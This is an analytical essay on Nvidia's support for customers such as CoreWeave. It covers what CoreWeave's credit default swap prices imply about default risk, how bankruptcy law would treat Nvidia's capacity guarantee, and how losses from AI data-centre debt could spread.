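In November 2025 Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo rejecting comparisons with Lucent and with Enron, the energy company that hid its debts. The memo responded to a newsletter whose author had used AI to analyse Nvidia's accounts and concluded that inventories were piling up and customers couldn't pay, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst*. Later results have not supported that accusation. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled over the following year, and customers kept paying.

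Reports of the memo differ on how much Nvidia denied. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reports that Nvidia said it wasn't engaged in vendor financing, which the article defines as investing in or lending to customers. The denial was wrong by that definition, because Nvidia already owned shares in CoreWeave. Briefly's *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* reports a narrower claim, that Nvidia doesn't depend on such arrangements for its revenue. That claim was reasonable in late 2025, when Nvidia's investments were still small compared with its sales.

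Yahoo Finance reports that the memo left Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, short sellers who bet on share prices falling, with doubts. Zitron mocked the memo's reassurances in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. In *Is Nvidia Investing In CoreWeave, Or Its Own Next Quarter?*, Jain (2026) applied the telecom comparison to the $2 billion share purchase two months later, and wrote of the earlier booms that "The sales were real. The capital was circular." In October 2026, 杨 (2026) likened the purchase to dot-com vendor financing in *算力租赁公司CoreWeave业务扩张的后盾是英伟达*, a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report, and warned that CoreWeave's borrowing would stop working if GPUs lost their value. Tunguz drew the opposite conclusion from the history, mainly because Nvidia's largest customers are so profitable.

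The memo also said customers paid within 53 days on average. But Nvidia's August 2026 report described longer terms, up to a year for some investment-grade customers. A year's delay in paying for a $1 billion order is in effect a $1 billion loan. A buyer that would otherwise borrow at 5 percent saves about $50 million in interest.

Nvidia lends to customers in this sense, but not to the kind that ruined Lucent. CoreWeave almost certainly doesn't qualify for the longer payment terms, since some of its bonds yield more than 16 percent. Nvidia gives strong companies time to pay and supports weaker ones by buying their shares or guaranteeing their income and rent.

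The extra credit seems modest so far, at roughly $7 billion. By July 2026 the average time customers took to pay had risen to about 60 days. If it had stayed at 53, they would have owed Nvidia about $56 billion instead of $63 billion.

Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, finds a sharper rise in average payment time, from 45 days to 60 in a single quarter, and contrasts 64 percent growth in unpaid bills with 18 percent growth in sales. But the growth in unpaid bills is measured over the two quarters since January, and the growth in sales over only one. Over the same two quarters, quarterly sales grew 41 percent and average payment time rose from about 51 days to 60. Tunguz suggests that a further rise would show Nvidia extending more credit to buyers that can't fund themselves. It could equally mean that rich customers had started to conserve cash, which might be a worse sign for Nvidia's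 orders.

By August 2026 Nvidia was defending its support more than denying it. In its commentary on that quarter's results, reproduced by Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia described many AI cloud companies and model developers as "growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles support". Lucent could have described its carriers similarly. Kress told analysts, "we know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She argued that the AI developers Nvidia backs have proven technology and soaring use, and that they will become the largest technology companies in history. The new carriers mostly lacked that kind of use. The rest of her argument is a forecast, and Nvidia has committed money based on it.

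## What would happen if CoreWeave could not pay its debts

Investors can insure against a CoreWeave default by buying credit default swaps, whose price nearly tripled between June and late November 2026. The buyer pays the seller a yearly fee, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount insured. If CoreWeave defaults, the seller pays the buyer the part of the debt that creditors don't recover.

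At 1,194.5 basis points, for example, insuring $10 million of bonds costs about $1.19 million a year. If CoreWeave defaulted and its bonds were then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay $6 million. (With risky borrowers, buyers usually pay 5 percent a year plus a lump sum at the start, and traders convert the two into a single yearly price.)

### From a price to a probability of default

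Spreads on CoreWeave's five-year credit default swaps peaked in December 2025 and fell to 452 basis points in June 2026, according to *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* (Stanciuc, 2026). They reached 1,194.5 basis points on 15 October, a record at the time. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports a new record of 1,314 on 25 November.

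News reports often convert these prices into probabilities of default. If a seller expects creditors to recover a fraction R of what CoreWeave owes, and the chance of default in a year is h, the seller expects to lose about h × (1 − R) a year for each dollar insured. A yearly fee of s equals that loss when h = s/(1 − R). With a 40 percent recovery, a fee of 1,194.5 basis points implies a default rate of 0.11945/0.6, or about 20 percent a year.

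If the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without a default is exp(−hT), so:

probability of default = 1 − exp(−s·T/(1 − R))

For five years at October's price, this is 1 − exp(−0.995), or about 63 percent. That matches the "more than 60%" in news reports. The assumed recovery matters a good deal:

| Date in 2026 | Basis points a year | Creditors recover 20% | Creditors recover 40% | Creditors recover 60% |
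|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 452 | 25% | 31% | 43% |
| 15 October | 1,194.5 | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| 25 November | 1,314 | 56% | 67% | 81% |

Traders assume, mostly by convention, that bondholders would recover 40 percent of what they are owed in a default. That may be too high for CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, because other lenders have first claim on many of the machines. If bondholders would recover only 20 percent, the same swap prices imply a lower chance of default, because the swap seller would lose more in a default.

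Even with the right recovery rate, the formula doesn't directly forecast default, because sellers charge more than their expected loss. They want this extra, called a risk premium, because they can lose a lot at once, probably when their other AI investments are also falling. Suppose sellers think CoreWeave has a 10 percent chance of defaulting each year. With a 40 percent recovery, their expected loss is 600 basis points a year. If they charge 1,194.5, about half the price is risk premium, and the chance of default within five years is 39 percent rather than the 63 percent the formula gives.

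The formula can be misleading, as it is for Nvidia's own swaps. Stanciuc reports that they hit a record 82 basis points in July 2026, when investors were uneasy about $750 billion of announced AI deals. The same calculation gives Nvidia a 7 percent chance of defaulting within five years. This is hard to believe of a company that earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter. Historically, well under 1 percent of companies with similarly high credit ratings have defaulted within five years. Most of the swaps' price must be risk premium, though the rise suggests that Nvidia's promises to other companies had started to worry some of its creditors.

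Prices for these swaps can also change quickly. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites CNBC figures from the day of the October record that show a peak above 1,140 basis points and a latest price near 1,038. With a 40 percent recovery, 1,038 implies a 58 percent chance of default, so whether the headline probability was above 60 percent depended on which quote a reporter used. All these prices are still high. Gavan Nolan, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told CNBC that 1,000 basis points or more is generally a sign of distress.

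### Why creditors became more worried in the autumn

Creditors seemed fairly relaxed in June. Applied Digital, a developer, raised $1.59 billion that month at 7 percent interest for a data centre that CoreWeave leases. It had paid 10 percent in November 2025, according to Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave also sold its own bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. By mid-October those bonds yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

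CoreWeave doesn't seem to have lost customers over that period, but its debt grew by about a third in the third quarter alone. Owen argues that the open question was whether cash would arrive in time, which fits the figures better than a collapse in demand does.

Part of the rise had to do with AI debt in general. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors were also buying protection against a default by Oracle, an older and much larger software and cloud company. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that in early November CNBC linked the higher borrowing costs to new political obstacles for data centres. At that time, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. If CoreWeave's swaps were still above 1,000 basis points, Nvidia's must have been above about 125, well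 beyond their July record.

CoreWeave's shares fell 25 percent in a week in October. Management responded that the backlog, then $104 billion, could cover its debt commitments, EconoTimes reports in *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). Owen puts CoreWeave's debt and other obligations at more than $51 billion, about half the backlog. The backlog is only a partial answer, though, because CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, rent and staff out of that revenue. If it kept 60 cents of each dollar after those costs (an invented figure), it would have about $62 billion left, enough to cover the $51 billion. But CoreWeave would also have to buy many more machines to earn the full $104 billion, and it would borrow to do so.

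### What changed in November

The most important good news for creditors in CoreWeave's November results was its decision not to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at prevailing yields. The parent's debt is the most exposed if CoreWeave fails, because lenders to subsidiaries have first claim on the machines they financed.

CoreWeave's bond maturing in 2032 yielded more than 16 percent by early November. At a 16 percent yield, a bond with its 9.625 percent coupon and five and a half years left trades at roughly 77 cents on the dollar. The lower price doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on existing bonds, but $5 billion of new debt at 16 percent would cost $316 million a year more than at June's 9.675 percent.

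Dina reports that Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, still projected some new parent-level debt through 2027, but less than $5 billion. CoreWeave also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them at the mid-November price of $57.44 would raise about $2 billion, as much as Nvidia paid for 23 million shares in January.

The new shares in this plan help existing bondholders, since shareholders take losses first. The new project loans are cheaper for CoreWeave but put more machines and contracts beyond bondholders' reach.

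Shareholders reacted more favorably to the results than buyers of default insurance did. CoreWeave's shares jumped after the announcement, and again on 23 November with the news of Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. If Prior's figure is right, the swaps reached their record high two days later. Both reactions can be rational, because a shareholder profits from even a modest chance of great success, while a bondholder can at best be repaid in full with interest.

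### Huang's claim that CoreWeave needs no backstop

On 15 October, the day the swaps first passed 1,190 basis points, Huang told Bloomberg that CoreWeave was growing stronger and that Nvidia didn't need to backstop it. "Their cost of capital is actually decreasing," he said.

Huang had a point about loans secured on contracts with creditworthy customers, which cost CoreWeave about half as much as its oldest loan of this kind. But he was wrong about unsecured borrowing, the cost of which had risen by more than five percentage points since June.

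Huang's remark about a backstop makes sense only if he meant a further one, because the capacity guarantee runs until April 2032 whether or not Nvidia thinks CoreWeave needs it. With machines so scarce, he may well have been right that CoreWeave didn't need Nvidia to fill its data centres in 2026, but that is little evidence of whether it can repay its debts in 2029.

### If customers leave but CoreWeave stays solvent

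The capacity guarantee works best if CoreWeave loses customers but can still pay its bills. But Nvidia's payments would be small compared with CoreWeave's debts. The whole reserved block is worth about $0.95 billion a year on average, which wouldn't cover the $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest CoreWeave expected to pay in the last quarter of 2026, even if the machines cost nothing to run.

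Suppose CoreWeave collects $20 billion a year from customers, spends $19 billion on running costs and loan payments, and can't cut those costs quickly. Suppose too that any customers it loses leave the whole reserved block empty, so Nvidia pays the full $0.95 billion:

| Income lost from customers | Result without Nvidia | Result with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion left over | No need for the full guarantee |
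| $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion short | $0.45 billion left over |
| $4 billion | $3 billion short | $2.05 billion short |

In this example, CoreWeave can pay its debts without Nvidia's help if it loses less than $1 billion, or 5 percent, of its customers' payments. If it loses between $1 billion and $1.95 billion (5 to 10 percent), it can pay only with the help Nvidia has promised. If it loses more, it needs additional help.

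The guarantee will still be in force when CoreWeave's recent loans fall due. The loans of March, May and August 2026 are all due by March 2032, a month before the guarantee ends. A five-year loan signed in late 2027 would fall due after the guarantee had ended.

CoreWeave could also miss a payment or break a loan's terms without going bankrupt. Lenders often prefer to renegotiate, as some did after the construction delay of autumn 2025, because the machines are worth more while customers are paying to use them. The disclosed reasons for ending Nvidia's agreement don't include a missed loan payment alone, so the guarantee could keep bringing in money during the talks.

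### If CoreWeave enters bankruptcy

Under its terms, Nvidia's agreement can end if an insolvency proceeding isn't dismissed within 90 days, so creditors could lose the guarantee when they most need it. However, US bankruptcy law makes this clause harder to enforce than its wording suggests.

Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code generally prevents a party from ending a contract merely because the other party is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract has an "ipso facto" clause that allows it. The rule covers contracts under which both sides still have substantial duties. Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave almost certainly qualifies, because Nvidia still has to buy unsold capacity and CoreWeave still has to provide it. A bankruptcy filing would also trigger an automatic stay, so Nvidia would normally need the court's permission to end the agreement for another reason.

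CoreWeave could then choose whether to keep the contract. To keep it, the company would have to fix most past breaches and show that it could meet the contract's terms in future. It could usually also transfer the contract to whoever bought the business, so a bidder for the machines might also get Nvidia's promise to buy capacity and pay more, leaving more money for creditors.

The law makes an exception for contracts to lend money or provide "financial accommodations" to the bankrupt company, so that nobody has to make new loans to a borrower that has just failed. Nvidia might argue that its promise amounts to credit support. If a court agreed, Nvidia could enforce the insolvency clause, and CoreWeave could not keep the contract.

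Courts tend to read this exception narrowly, and Nvidia's case for using it doesn't look strong. Nvidia receives computing in return for its payments, and it has described the agreement as a way to secure capacity. That description would help CoreWeave's creditors hold Nvidia to the agreement. Nvidia would have a better chance of escaping it if a court accepted the critics' view that the deal is financing.

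Creditors are probably in more danger from CoreWeave failing to deliver capacity than from the insolvency clause. Nvidia owes money only if CoreWeave provides working capacity, and a bankrupt company may struggle to pay for the electricity, buildings and staff this requires. If the full block brought in about $80 million a month and cost $30 million to run, both the company and its lenders would have good reason to keep it running. But if a landlord or power supplier cut off the site, income from it would stop, and the court couldn't make Nvidia pay for machines that were switched off.

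The type of bankruptcy therefore matters. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, CoreWeave would keep operating while it negotiated with creditors, and customers such as Meta would probably want to keep their machines. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee would sell the assets. Nvidia's guarantee would then probably be worth nothing unless the trustee sold running data centres together with their contracts.

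If CoreWeave could not pay its debts, lenders with a claim on particular machines would normally be paid first from the income those machines earned. Holders of the parent company's ordinary bonds would get what was left. Shareholders, including Nvidia, would usually get nothing until all creditors had been paid.

### What Nvidia could lose

Nvidia's losses would come from several places:

| Possible loss | Rough size | What could reduce it |
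|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave shares | $2.7 billion at the mid-November price | Selling before a failure, though that could hasten it |
| Capacity payments | Up to $6.3 billion through April 2032 | Nvidia gets computing in return |
| Profit on CoreWeave's future orders | Perhaps $19 billion a year | Other customers may buy the chips |
| Lower prices because of cheap used machines | Depends on how many machines lose their tenants | Machines with paying customers stay in use |

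The shares and the maximum capacity payments add up to $9 billion, or about 14 percent of the $65.3 billion that Nvidia earned in the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia is unlikely to lose the full $9 billion, because that would require it to pay for the whole block for years and get nothing useful from it. Nvidia has separately committed $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, so it could presumably use some of the machines.

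Lost orders could cost Nvidia more. CoreWeave plans to spend about $38 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which would be about $25 billion of CoreWeave's spending. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so if all $25 billion were going to Nvidia, losing those orders would reduce its profit by about $19 billion a year, or $4.8 billion a quarter. The quarterly amount is 6 percent of Nvidia's operating profit in the October quarter.

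The true figure could be higher, because CoreWeave leases many of its buildings and equipment may therefore make up more than two-thirds of its spending. It could also be lower, because some of that equipment comes from other suppliers. Nvidia would lose the whole amount only if nobody else wanted the chips, which is unlikely in a shortage.

Many of CoreWeave's machines would keep running for the same customers after a bankruptcy, and a bankruptcy would not create any new ones. It is therefore less likely to flood the market with cheap GPUs than people often imagine. The trouble for Nvidia would come from machines that had lost their customers and from new owners who had bought machines cheaply.

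Suppose an AI cloud company buys a $300,000 server and needs to charge $100,000 a year to run it and repay its loan. A competitor that buys the same kind of server from a bankrupt company for $100,000 might need to charge only $50,000 a year. If the competitor cuts its price, the first company earns less and can buy fewer new servers. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which limits the damage to Nvidia, but this advantage matters less where buildings already have spare power that nobody else wants.

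### Whether Nvidia would have to rescue CoreWeave

CoreWeave's lenders might hope that Nvidia would keep it from failing, and Nvidia could afford to help. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's interest exceeded its adjusted operating profit by about $470 million. Covering that gap for a year would cost $1.9 billion, which Nvidia earns in about three days. Loan repayments would add to the cost.

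Nvidia's stronger reason to rescue CoreWeave would be to protect its sales to similar companies. In the October quarter, it sold $47.5 billion of products to the customer group that includes AI cloud companies. If CoreWeave failed, lenders might charge the others more or stop lending to them. If a rescue cost Nvidia $10 billion and it recovered none of that, the rescue would still pay for itself at a 75 percent margin by saving about $13 billion of sales, or only 7 percent of a year's sales to the group. Nvidia might therefore rationally spend more on a rescue than it would lose from CoreWeave's failure alone.

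A rescue would save very few sales in a shortage, though. It could save many in a glut, but several AI cloud companies would probably be in trouble at once. Ten rescues at $10 billion each would cost $100 billion, and rescuing the first company would encourage lenders to expect rescues for the rest.

Nvidia would also have cheaper options than a full rescue, much of which would go to bondholders who bought CoreWeave's debt at high yields because they knew it was risky. Nvidia could let them take losses and then invest in the reorganised company, or rent the machines from whoever took them over. Either would help keep its chips in use without repaying old debts. Even a supplier with much to lose may stop funding a customer. In 2001 Lucent refused Winstar another $90 million, although it had far more than that at stake.

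The swap prices suggest that investors don't count on a rescue. If they were sure Nvidia would repay CoreWeave's creditors, insuring CoreWeave's debt should cost about as much as insuring Nvidia's, apart from differences in how easily the two contracts trade. In early November it cost about eight times as much. Investors may still expect some help, such as more share purchases or later payment dates for chips, since the price could have been even higher if they expected none. Nvidia has said it will stay "selective", which leaves it free to help or refuse.

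The argument that Nvidia would be forced to act is therefore too strong. Nvidia would have good reasons to prevent a disorderly collapse in which machines shut down and other borrowers lost their funding, but much weaker reasons to save CoreWeave's shareholders and bondholders, even though it is a large shareholder itself.

### How the losses could spread

The Federal Reserve examined this kind of risk in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026, which has a new section on borrowing for data centres. The report uses "circular financing" to mean credit support combined with share purchases. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary, explains that chip makers often guarantee the future value of GPUs so that AI companies can borrow to buy them, and often buy shares in the same companies.

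Suppose a lender finances $100 million of GPUs and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth $40 million after three years. If the borrower cannot repay the loan and the GPUs sell for $25 million, the chip maker pays the missing $15 million. Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave covers unsold computing capacity instead of the chips' resale price. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, and its promise, like the guarantee, would become costly if demand for GPUs fell.

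The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quotes the Fed's warning that these figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. They add up many years of payments at face value, and some of those payments may never fall due. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the same companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

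Guarantees for other companies make up little of the $3 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and got $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% |

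The $3 trillion total excludes Nvidia's $105 billion of guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which came too late to be counted. Including them would bring guarantees to about 7 percent of the total. The $6.3 billion CoreWeave order would be about 0.2 percent. Most of the $3 trillion is for things that large technology companies plan to use themselves, rather than money promised to weaker companies.

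Even so, those ordinary contracts can spread losses, because developers and suppliers borrow against them. The Fed warned that large technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" through these connections, and that their exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting data centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private lenders, utilities and related borrowers. Much of that exposure would be safe in almost any downturn, and the figure is not an estimate of what the banks might lose.

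If CoreWeave stopped paying rent on the data centre that Applied Digital financed in June, Applied Digital would have to find another tenant or pay bondholders from other income. A fund that owned Applied Digital's bonds might also own CoreWeave's and lose money on both. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the newer ways of financing data centres leave investors dependent on a few tenants and make promises of support harder to see.

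Investors and lenders could then become wary of companies that had lost nothing. Barr said a lack of clear information can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." If a lender can't tell which developers depend on CoreWeave, it may charge all of them more. This could delay a sound project that needed new loans at that time, along with its chip orders.

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. In a Fed survey of 23 market participants in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. Part of that concern was about share prices and cyberattacks, not loans.

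Through late October, investors were still treating CoreWeave's troubles as largely confined to the company. Spreads on high-yield corporate bonds had risen only slightly since the Fed's previous report, and spreads on safer corporate bonds had barely changed. The Fed's data end on 28 October, four weeks before CoreWeave's credit default swaps reached 1,314 basis points.
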